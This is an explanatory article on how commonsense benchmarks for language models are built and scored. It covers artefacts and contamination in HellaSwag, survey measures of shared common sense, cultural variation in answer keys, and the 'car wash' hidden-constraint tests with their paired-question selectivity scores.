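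Contamination cannot so easily explain consistent mistakes. Llama gave the same wrong answer with and without the question in 26% of cases, and Pythia, an older model, did so in 39%. If the models had memorised the answers, they should have chosen the right ones. Some feature of the wrong endings, such as their length or style, led the models to choose them.

Chizhov and colleagues also measured how closely each question resembled those in HellaSwag's public training set. The questions on which a model's choice stayed the same were no closer to the training set than the others. This check is limited because it does not show whether a model's training text included the validation questions themselves. The researchers accept that they cannot completely rule out contamination in models whose developers keep the training data secret. Contamination may well have raised some scores, but the endings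 contain artefacts whether or not a model has seen them before.

Contamination and artefacts need different remedies. Keeping the questions private, as SimpleBench does, makes a model less likely to memorise them but leaves any artefacts in place. Correcting the wrong answers and publishing the new version removes artefacts but leaves the set open to contamination. Neither remedy prevents what computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. A model that has read hundreds of puzzles about melting ice may solve a new one but be unable to solve one about melting butter. Developers can also adapt to a benchmark without seeing its answers. Bean and colleagues point out that developers who keep the training methods that raise a popular score and drop the rest gradually fit their models to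 that test.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

A test with artefacts could still be useful if the models that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks and eight outside tasks, and also scored the models on a repaired version of each benchmark.

Two of the repairs removed questions. GoldenSwag, which came from an earlier version of the HellaSwag audit, keeps only about 1,500 of the 10,000 questions, and a filtered version of Social IQa keeps about 1,300 of 2,000. Two others, WinoWhat and Physical IQA-RUP, reword the questions of WinoGrande and Physical IQA. Besides the task about characters' false beliefs, the outside tasks include recognising sarcasm and indirect requests, filling a gap about time in a dialogue, and judging whether a series of physical events is plausible.

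Gevers and Daelemans compared the order of the models on each benchmark with their order on each outside task, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models are tied, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a task. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so their squares add to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The measure does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which suits a buyer who only wants to know which model is better.

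Averaged over the eight tasks, the correlations were modest, and the repaired versions did no better than the originals:

| Benchmark | Original | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Social IQa | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Three of the repairs hardly changed the order of the models. If an artefact helps every model about equally, removing it lowers all the scores but leaves the ranking unchanged. WinoWhat did change the order, but its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. The rankings were also of limited use for choosing a model. On average, a model's rank differed by about six places between a benchmark and a task, and typically only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

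### Common sense or general ability?

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The significant positive correlations were mainly with the false-belief and physical-plausibility tasks, and to a lesser extent with sarcasm. To test how far these correlations reflect general ability, Gevers and Daelemans also gave the models questions on grammar, advanced science, and mathematics and logic. Scores on the mathematics and logic questions also predicted performance on the false-belief task, although those questions have little to do with what people believe.

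The researchers used partial correlation to separate the two explanations. They estimated where a model should rank on a benchmark and on an outside task, based on its size, its family (a developer's series, such as Llama 3) and its scores on the control questions. They then looked only at the differences between the actual and expected ranks. If HellaSwag measures something beyond general ability, a model that does better than expected on it should also do better than expected on a task that needs the same common sense.

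They also had to correct for the number of comparisons. Eight versions of the benchmarks and eight tasks make 64 pairs, and if none were related, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. After a standard correction, none of the partial correlations was significant, though some remained large, especially between HellaSwag and the physical-plausibility task. With only 23 models and so many controls, the test could detect only very strong relationships, so the lack of significant results does not prove that the benchmarks add nothing.

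In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether commonsense scores help to predict how a newly released family of models will do on an outside task. They fitted a prediction formula to five of the six families, used it to predict how each model in the remaining family would do, and repeated this for every family. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for predictions worse than that.

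Adding commonsense scores to a formula that used only model size and general ability raised its R² from about −0.28 to 0.48 on the false-belief task and from 0.04 to 0.45 on the physical-plausibility task. Predictions for presupposition (a sentence's background assumptions) improved less. For three other tasks, the result depended on how the researchers measured accuracy, and predictions for emotion and sarcasm were worse than using the average. The two large gains are the best evidence that the scores contain useful information, but Gevers and Daelemans treat them as descriptive because they come from the best of several formulas and from only six model families.

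One suggested reason these two tasks succeeded is that they resemble the benchmarks. In both, the model has to choose the option that fits a character's beliefs or a series of physical changes, whereas an indirect request depends more on the speaker's intentions and the surrounding conversation. Across the whole study, benchmarks also correlated more weakly with tasks on the same subject than with tasks on a different one, although a social benchmark should predict social tasks better than physical ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a larger study of 53 models, similarly found that rankings on reasoning benchmarks resembled rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they resembled rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. A high score on Social IQa is therefore poor evidence of a separate social common sense.

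The study has other limits. The outside tasks contain between 31 and about 200 questions, so one question in the smallest task is worth more than three percentage points. They are also short tests scored by likelihood, so they may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a real conversation. The models all date from 2022 to 2024 and range from very weak to fairly strong. Such a wide range of ability tends to make rankings easier to predict than they would be among a few leading models with almost equal scores.

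### Repair, replace or keep?

Some researchers want to repair the existing test sets. Chizhov and colleagues propose that every option should be grammatical and make sense by itself, that the right answer should be clearly better than the others, that the options should have similar lengths, and that the answer should depend on the question. Repair takes little effort and makes individual scores easier to interpret. By Gemini's count, about 800 HellaSwag questions have more than one right answer, so a model can lose points for a sensible choice.

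The main objection to repairing benchmarks is Gevers and Daelemans' finding that cleaner questions did not better predict performance on other tasks. Heavy filtering can also narrow a test. Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing all the faulty items from HellaSwag would eliminate most of the video captions and leave mainly how-to articles. One reply is that predicting performance on other tasks is only one purpose of a benchmark. If a score of 90% partly reflects an ability to spot bad grammar, the score is worth correcting even if the ranking of models stays the same.

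Rewording can also test the models. Another of Mitchell's principles is to vary the items in ways that should not trouble a person who has the ability being tested. She and Martha Lewis gave GPT-3 and later GPT models puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet rearranged or replaced by symbols. People did about as well as they did with the ordinary alphabet, while the models did substantially worse. The models are old, and the puzzles test analogy, but the method applies equally to common sense.

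Others would replace multiple-choice sets with open-ended tasks, where a model must write its own answer or act. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions can be gamed and rarely resemble real use, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that current benchmarks concentrate on what models have already mastered and leave social and common-sense reasoning largely unmeasured. If so, improving the existing questions would still leave much of that reasoning untested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes basing tests on a list of human cognitive abilities drawn from psychology and neuroscience.

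Open-ended tests can distort scores too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal to find out what made two tests rank models alike. A shared scoring format had about twice the effect of a shared concept. Tests judged by a language model tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were meant to measure. If this holds for common sense, which the study did not cover separately, a model might do well on an open-ended test partly because judges give its writing style higher scores.

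Asking a model to explain its answer can reveal more than the answer alone, but the explanation may not be reliable. Mitchell's group gave visual puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for the rule behind each answer. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models did so about 70% of the time, and otherwise gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples by accident. Scoring only the answers would have missed this difference. However, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a model may produce a plausible explanation after the fact, so the rule it states may not be the one it used.

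The remaining option is to keep the old test sets as narrow indicators. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag may still give a "useful engineering signal", for example to a developer who is comparing small models and also looks at other tests. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that a benchmark score is evidence of performance on that benchmark and does not by itself measure broad common sense. This is the most modest position and fits the evidence best, but people seldom use the scores so cautiously. Mitchell quotes scholars who complain that AI companies test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about reasoning or understanding. Even a careful developer who chooses training data by its effect on HellaSwag may be misled, because the score partly rewards models for recognising garbled text.

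Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence that they measured what they were said to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Gevers and Daelemans want a stricter standard, under which scores on old, repaired and new tests would all have to predict performance on tasks outside the test better than general ability alone does.

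## Whose common sense does the answer key record?

Using an answer key means assuming that each question has one right answer and that everyone with common sense knows it. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) argue in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that a high score therefore shows only that a model resembles the person who designed the benchmark. One of their examples is the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". A designer might consider it obvious, but nine of the 21 people who rated it disagreed.

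### Agreement, and awareness of agreement

Whiting and Watts had proposed a way to measure such differences in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). Ruomeng Liu (2024) explains in slides on that study that the traditional notion of common sense is circular, because it defines common sense as what all sensible people believe and sensible people as those who have common sense. Whiting and Watts ask people whether they agree with a statement and whether they think most others would. This avoids the circularity because the researchers don't decide in advance who is sensible or which statements are true.

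Answers to the first question give the statement's consensus score. If p is the share of people who agree, then:

c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

The score is 0 when people split evenly, and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Answers to the second question give the awareness score a, the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The two scores combine into what Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality:

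m = √(c × a)

Two statements from the survey show how this works:

| Statement | Agree | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant is good at mathematics and logic | 89% | 78% | 100% | 88% |
| Experience is imperative to run a country | 86% | 73% | 95% | 83% |

Although 57% of people agreed with the saying about showing up, its consensus score is only 14%. Even if everyone had correctly predicted the majority opinion, the saying's commonsensicality could not have exceeded 38%.

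Multiplying the scores prevents a high score from making up for a low one. Suppose everyone at a party wants to go home, but each guest thinks the others want to stay. The statement "it is time to leave" has a consensus of 1 and an awareness of 0. The ordinary average of the two is 0.5, but the statement's commonsensicality is 0, because nobody can rely on a belief without knowing that others share it.

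The same formula also gives each person a score. It combines their consensus, the share of statements on which they side with the majority, with their awareness, the share on which they correctly predict the majority. Someone who sides with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts it on 45 scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%.

### How much people share

Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 statements from ConceptNet, ATOMIC, news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms and people who wrote statements on request. They had 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, nearly all in the United States, rate 50 statements each. Nguyen and colleagues report a median commonsensicality of 70% for statements and 79% for people.

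The type of statement made a large difference. Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, according to *Commonsensicality*, a page by the authors' research group, CSSLab. Statements of fact scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average. The group's *How "Common" is Common Sense?* reports that people predicted one another's views on technical topics almost perfectly. The type of person mattered less. Whiting says in a Knowledge at Wharton article that age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on a person's score, although people who were good at reading others' thoughts tended to score higher.

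A second measure, pq common sense, describes shared belief across a whole group as the fraction p of people who give the same responses to a fraction q of the statements. Whiting and Watts could not collect all nine million possible ratings, so they trained a statistical model on the 102,300 they had to predict the rest. They then looked for groups of people who gave the same responses within a sample of 50 statements. According to Ruomeng Liu, about 8% of people shared a quarter of the statements and almost nobody shared half. Liu adds that even these figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

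The figures sound more dramatic than they are because members of a group have to match on every one of its statements. If 90% of people accepted each statement, independently of the others, only about 28% would accept a given set of 12, and about 7% a set of 25. The sample also ranged from very commonsensical statements to very contentious ones. People may still agree that a ball is round, but the result suggests that hardly anyone would get full marks on a long and varied quiz if another person wrote the key.

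### Language models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements and scored their answers in the same way as people's. The models included small ones that anyone can download and commercial ones such as GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus. When comparing a model with a person, the researchers used only the 50 statements that person had rated.

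The models averaged 71.9%, and 25 of the 35 ranked below the median person. The best, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of people. Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third of people. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 points, but size explained little of the difference between families. Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small model from 2022, scored 80.4%, almost the same as the best version of GPT-4. The scores also did not correlate significantly with the models' ratings on LMArena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

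These results show that agreeing with the public is different from being a model that people like to use, but they less clearly show a lack of common sense. Half of the score depends on whether a model shares the majority's opinion, whatever that opinion is. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing that 80% of success is showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Knowing what people believe without believing all of it could equally be a sign of good judgement. Some of the statements are also political, such as "We should support abortion and woman's right to choose", on which 14 of the 35 models gave an answer that differed from the one they predicted most people would give. When the researchers counted only factual or physical statements, almost all the models scored significantly higher. The newest model, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and the researchers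 told it to answer without explaining its reasoning.

A second experiment tested whether a model can represent a whole population. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 70%, the researchers treated this as an imaginary population in which 70% of people agree. They calculated each statement's commonsensicality in that population and compared it with the statement's score in the real population. The correlation was 0.43 for the best models and 0.13 for GPT-4o. Scores from two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.60. Each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement, so some of the difference between the halves is due to chance rather than real disagreement.

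Many of the models put almost all their probability on one answer, so their imaginary populations were nearly unanimous on statements that divide real people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this comes from the later stages of training, which reward a single preferred answer. A benchmark designer who used such a model in place of human raters would lose most of the information about where people disagree.

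### Disputed answers and the highest possible score

The survey probably exaggerates how much people would disagree about benchmark questions, because few designers would put a campaign slogan in a test of common sense. Palta and colleagues (2024) had people rate how plausible each answer was for samples of questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. For 22.4% of the Social IQa questions, the answer people rated most plausible was not the one in the key. Many of the questions with such a mismatch were ambiguous or had answers that did not fit the question. Language models scored poorly on them, and their results varied widely. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, also found ambiguous wording and implausible answers in Social IQa, as well as duplicated questions.

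A system that always chose the answer these raters found most plausible would score 77.6% on the sample. Yet people and the UNICORN model both scored above 83% on Social IQa. UNICORN may have learned patterns in the answer key by training on the set. Some of the mismatches may also have been close calls that other raters would have decided differently. Palta and colleagues found that people agreed less about the best answer when the top two answers had similar ratings. The 77.6% is therefore an estimate, not a strict limit, but a score near 100% would suggest that a system had learned the key's mistakes.

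Even a careful answer key depends on who happened to write it. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) examined this variation, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls noise, in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Noise scatters judgements, whereas bias pushes them in one direction. They found that noise in the answers changed estimates of performance by almost 10 percent in some cases, even when a person took the test, and by more than 4 percent for ChatGPT.

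Noise limits the score of a perfect system too. Suppose two equally careful panels write keys for the same 100 questions and agree on 94 of them. A system that matches the first panel's key on every question will score 94% on the second, and no system can score 100% on both. If ChatGPT's result can move by four percent, a two-point lead over another model may disappear when a different panel writes the key.

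Collecting more ratings helps when people answer inconsistently because they are tired or misread the question, since those errors tend to cancel out. If people hold different beliefs, more ratings will only measure the split more precisely. Nguyen and colleagues argue that much of the variation comes from such differences in belief. Palta's results probably contain both error and real disagreement, since a badly worded question can confuse people who would otherwise agree.

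### Other languages and cultures

Most of the people in these studies read English, and the best-known benchmarks are in English too. *Global PIQA* (2025) presents a benchmark that more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote by hand, in 141 language varieties. The first part has separate questions for each language, and more than half of these refer to local foods, customs or other cultural features. The second part has questions that depend less on culture, translated into 131 varieties so that evaluators can compare a model's results on the same questions across languages.

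Leading models did well overall but worse in languages with little available text. In the translated part, accuracy differed by up to 68% between languages. This gap does not measure cultural difference, because the questions and answers were meant to be the same everywhere. A model that answers a question correctly in English but not in a less common language has the fact but cannot use it in that language. Evidence about cultural knowledge has to come from the locally written part. Those questions suit this purpose much better than translated American ones, although the researchers who wrote them may not be typical of their countries.

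In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks influence what models appear to be, as well as measuring them. If a test treats one society's outlook as correct, models that share it look capable, others look faulty, and other outlooks disappear from view. She calls this the risk of "reifying narrow cultural epistemologies", which means treating one culture's ways of knowing as simply how things are.

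Johnson's alternative compares a model's answers with the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. A Google model from 2022 was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from those in the Netherlands, on whether they would object to having homosexual neighbours. She also found that small changes of wording, such as asking how "unimportant" family is instead of how "important", could change a model's answer, so a model's apparent outlook may come partly from how the question is worded.

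### Where one answer is enough

A dropped glass breaks in Lagos just as it does in Oslo. Much physical common sense depends on gravity, heat and the strength of materials, which do not vary with culture, and the survey found the most agreement on this kind of statement. Johnson's examples concern religion, abortion and family, so they are weak evidence that a test about falling objects is biased.

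The survey only partly supports this reply, because nearly all its participants were in the United States. Their agreement does not show that people elsewhere agree with them, and Whiting and Watts describe research across cultures as a logical next step. Physical questions can also assume local knowledge. The Physical IQA question about separating an egg with a plastic bottle depends on air pressure, which works the same way everywhere, but also on familiarity with that kind of bottle. A person who has never handled one may understand suction and still fail the question.

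In the story of Anna's broken glass, whether shoes protect the children's feet is a question of physical fact. Whether the children would already have been wearing shoes indoors depends on the household, and often on the country. Whether Anna should offer to replace the glass, and whether Ben should accept, depends on local manners. A single answer key is reasonable for the first question if the wording is clear. For the others, it records the expectations of a particular group, and critics such as Johnson are right to ask which group.

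### Three ways to mark a disputed question

Suppose a benchmark asks what Ben will do first after Anna breaks his glass, and 100 people answer:

- Tell her not to worry: 48
- Fetch a broom: 44
- Ask her to pay for it: 8

With a single key, the first answer earns the point and the second earns nothing, although only four fewer people chose it.

The simplest remedy is to accept both answers. This takes little work and suits questions that are merely ambiguous. But a program that guesses will then be right two times in three instead of one, so the question is less useful for separating good models from bad ones. The designer also has to decide how popular an answer must be before it counts.

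Graded plausibility keeps more of the information. People rate each answer on a scale, and evaluators check whether the model's ratings are similar. *The Plausibility Machine Commonsense (PMC) Dataset* (Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) took this approach. Many people rated an existing set of statements on a finer scale than "plausible" or "implausible". A model would lose little for slightly preferring the broom, but a lot for expecting Ben to demand payment. However, collecting many ratings is expensive, and averaging them can hide disagreement. A middling score for "ask her to pay" could mean that everyone finds it a little odd, or that half the raters find it normal and half find it outrageous.

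The third remedy is to name a reference population and score a model by how well it matches or predicts that group's answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to any population, and Johnson's comparison with survey data from different countries takes a similar approach. This makes the choice of group explicit, but someone still has to choose the group, just as someone has to choose the values built into an alignment scorecard. Dividing people by age or education may not help much, since those traits hardly affected scores in the American survey. Differences between countries may be larger, but that survey can't show whether they are.

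A reference population is a poor standard for physical questions because the majority can be wrong. Many people expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a lighter one of the same size, and a model that answered correctly would lose points under Nguyen and colleagues' scoring. A designer can test whether a squeezed bottle lifts an egg yolk, but has to ask people in Osaka whether dinner guests there expect their host to offer them slippers.

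## Why do strong language models fail some easy questions?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. All four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides the right answer. The post drew more than 900 comments on the discussion site Hacker News. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that some commenters linked the mistake to the frame problem, since the assistants had missed a relevant unstated fact.

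### 53 models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports results from Opper, which sells software for connecting products to language models. Opper asked each model the car wash question and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 models correctly chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five answered correctly every time, 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. The usual reason given for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

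More capable models did not reliably do better. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were always wrong.

Some right answers were given for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first attempt, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still gave the wrong answer, recommending walking.

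Opper also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. Some respondents probably answered without reading carefully, so the figure may understate what they know. It still counts against the common claim that anyone would get such questions right.

Opper has a commercial interest in these results, because Wunderlich recommends giving models more context, which the company's product does. The company has published its data, so others can check the counts. Testing a single question cannot show how common such failures are, which is the more serious limit.

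IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* gives a more relaxed interpretation. In it, IBM researcher Chris Hay said that the failing models were typically small or had "thinking" switched off, meaning that they did not write out their reasoning before answering. In Opper's data, a reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 was right eight times and the non-reasoning version never was, which supports him. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's perfect score does not fit his claim about size. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky said that the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned the answer from the internet. If she is right, a newer model that says "drive" may only be repeating what people wrote about the puzzle.

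### Sweeping the distance

A correct answer is hard to interpret even without contamination. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may answer "drive" because it took into account that the car must be there, or because it generally tends to recommend driving. To distinguish between these explanations, they examined how changing the question affects the answer.

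They first tested seven models whose developers have released the files, which makes it possible to read off the exact probability of each answer. They used the question with 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop at each distance, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The score at distance d is:

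s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score above zero means the model favors walking, and a score below zero means it favors driving. For the coffee shop, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be below zero at every distance. If the decision depended only on the constraint that the car must be at the car wash, the line would also be flat, because that constraint is the same at any distance.

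None of the seven models produced a flat line. The car-wash curve had the same falling shape as the coffee-shop curve but lay lower, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, prefers driving from | Car wash, prefers driving from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
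| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3.5-27B makes the familiar mistake in this way. When the car wash is ten metres away, the model's score is +2.4, which means "walk" is about 11 times as probable as "drive". The goal of washing the car lowers the score from +6.1 to +2.4, so the purpose of the trip does affect the decision, but the short distance outweighs it. At one kilometre, the distance favours walking less, and the model chooses driving. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but does not determine it.

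GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving in every wording of the original question. The purpose of the trip shifted its preference toward driving by an average of 2.5, which was not unusually large and about the same as for Qwen3.5-27B. But GPT-OSS-120B had only a slight preference for walking to begin with, even for coffee ten metres away, so this shift was enough to produce the right answer. Someone who saw only that answer might credit the model with understanding the constraint.

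The researchers found the same pattern with a petrol station and a tyre shop. The two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and errand, but almost any two falling curves correlate strongly. The better evidence is that six of the models changed their answer about the car wash as the distance grew, although the distance doesn't affect whether the car must come.

There are other reasons for caution. A model that always prefers driving, and prefers it more strongly at ten kilometres, is not making a mistake, so requiring a flat line is a strict standard. The coffee-shop questions also never mention a car, so part of the shift may come from an association between "car" and "drive". And the researchers measured the probabilities before the models had written any reasoning, and that reasoning may be where Hay's "thinking" would have helped. In two further sweeps,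 one varying the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, the shift was large enough for most models to choose correctly at every value.

### Pairs with and without the constraint

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the probabilities needed for such sweeps, so Li and colleagues built two sets of questions that work with any model. The first, HOB, has 500 questions and shows how widely the failure occurs. It covers five kinds of hidden constraint:

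- **Presence:** an object has to be at the destination, like the car.
- **Capability:** the chosen means cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot.
- **Validity:** something rules out the action, such as driving on a flat tyre.
- **Scope:** the business does not offer the service.
- **Procedure:** a step is missing or the place is closed.

When the constraint applied, 14 models answered 84.2% of the questions correctly on average, but only 61.5% of those about presence. The averages for the other four kinds of question ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. On 19 scenarios that each had three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the misleading detail was strongest to 84.3% when it was weakest. For example, the detail was weaker when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

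The second set, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios in matched pairs. In the "active" version the hidden constraint applies, and in the "removed" version a small edit removes it. In one scenario, the researchers changed only "couch" to "lamp". A couch is too heavy to carry on foot and a lamp is not, so the better choice changes. The two versions never differ in length by more than two words.

Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the best action in both. Two others had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The researchers had planned to require a naturalness rating of 4 out of 5 but lowered this to 3, because no scenario that met the other standards would have passed. The questions are therefore carefully controlled but sometimes a little stilted.

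Li and colleagues then gave ten models each version seven times and calculated two proportions. p_A is how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint is active. p_R is how often it chooses that same action when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

Applied to the car wash, p_A would be how often the model drives when the purpose is to wash the car, and p_R how often it drives when the purpose is only to buy a gift card there. A perfect model would always drive in the first case and always walk in the second, so its selectivity would be 1. The formula gives these results for an imaginary model, two real ones and the human raters:

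- **A model that always says "drive":** 1 − 1 = 0
- **Claude Opus 4.6:** 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82
- **GPT-5.4:** 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61
- **Human raters:** 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86, or 0.87 before rounding

The first model would get full marks on a test that included only the active versions, even though it ignores the purpose of the trip. A model that always answers "walk" also has a selectivity of 0, and so does one that answers at random.

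Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an active constraint, but it behaved as if the constraint still applied in 18% of its answers to the removed versions. GPT-5.4 made both kinds of mistake, with accuracy of 92% on the active versions and 69% on the removed ones, an average of about 81%. Testing only the active versions would overstate its performance by about 11 percentage points.

In general, the overstatement is half the difference between the two error rates, or ½(p_R − (1 − p_A)). It is positive whenever a model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models did.

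### A different ranking

Pairing also changes which models look best:

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Rank by p_A | Rank by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
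| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 climbs from fifth to second. The order at the top is uncertain because, with 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence intervals for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.82 to 0.92) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74 to 0.89) overlap considerably. The gap between the top four and GPT-5.4 is much more certain.

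Li and colleagues report that nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. But the raters' score of 0.87 lies inside the intervals of the top four models, so there is clear evidence that people did better than only the other six. The human score is also inflated, because the researchers chose the scenarios on which these same raters agreed. They acknowledge this and suggest having new raters answer the finished set.

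Choosing the cautious action may not always be a mistake. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to wash a car defeats the purpose of the trip. Selectivity counts both errors equally, but a developer who cares mainly about avoiding useless advice might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint, to DeepSeek R1, which missed one in about 4% of its answers. That developer would still need both proportions, because p_A alone is not enough to distinguish a careful model from one that always recommends the cautious option.

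The models were still making the original mistake in July 2026, when the researchers collected these answers. On the 16 scenarios about presence, the ten models chose the right action in 73% of active versions, compared with 92% or more for each of the other kinds of scenario. GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said to drive 46% of the time on average. These results do not cover models released since August 2026, some of which may do better.

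### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests for similar failures beyond walking and driving, using 100 questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or call the provider. Tang gave the questions to eight versions of Claude and GPT models, and another language model marked the answers.

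Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did worst, at 39.7%. Questions with an implicit physical constraint, such as the one about the boat, were among the hardest, with an average of 40%. Models also failed questions in Chinese, where average accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points lower than in English. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking did better in Chinese (83.3%) than in English (77.3%).

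BrainBench supports the view that strong models fail a variety of easy-looking questions, but its details are less reliable. Tang reports asking each question ten times, yet gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would be three runs of 100 questions. The category scores also fit three runs, because they move in steps of about 6.7 points, or one response in 15. If there were only three runs, a model had to answer a question correctly three times rather than ten to be counted as consistently correct, which is a much easier standard.

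Tang had no formal human baseline either, and calls the questions trivially easy because they were designed to be. On three of the questions, no model ever gave a correct answer. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether the models share a weakness or the answer key is wrong. The questions also don't come in pairs, so a model that habitually treats questions as tricks might do well for the wrong reason.

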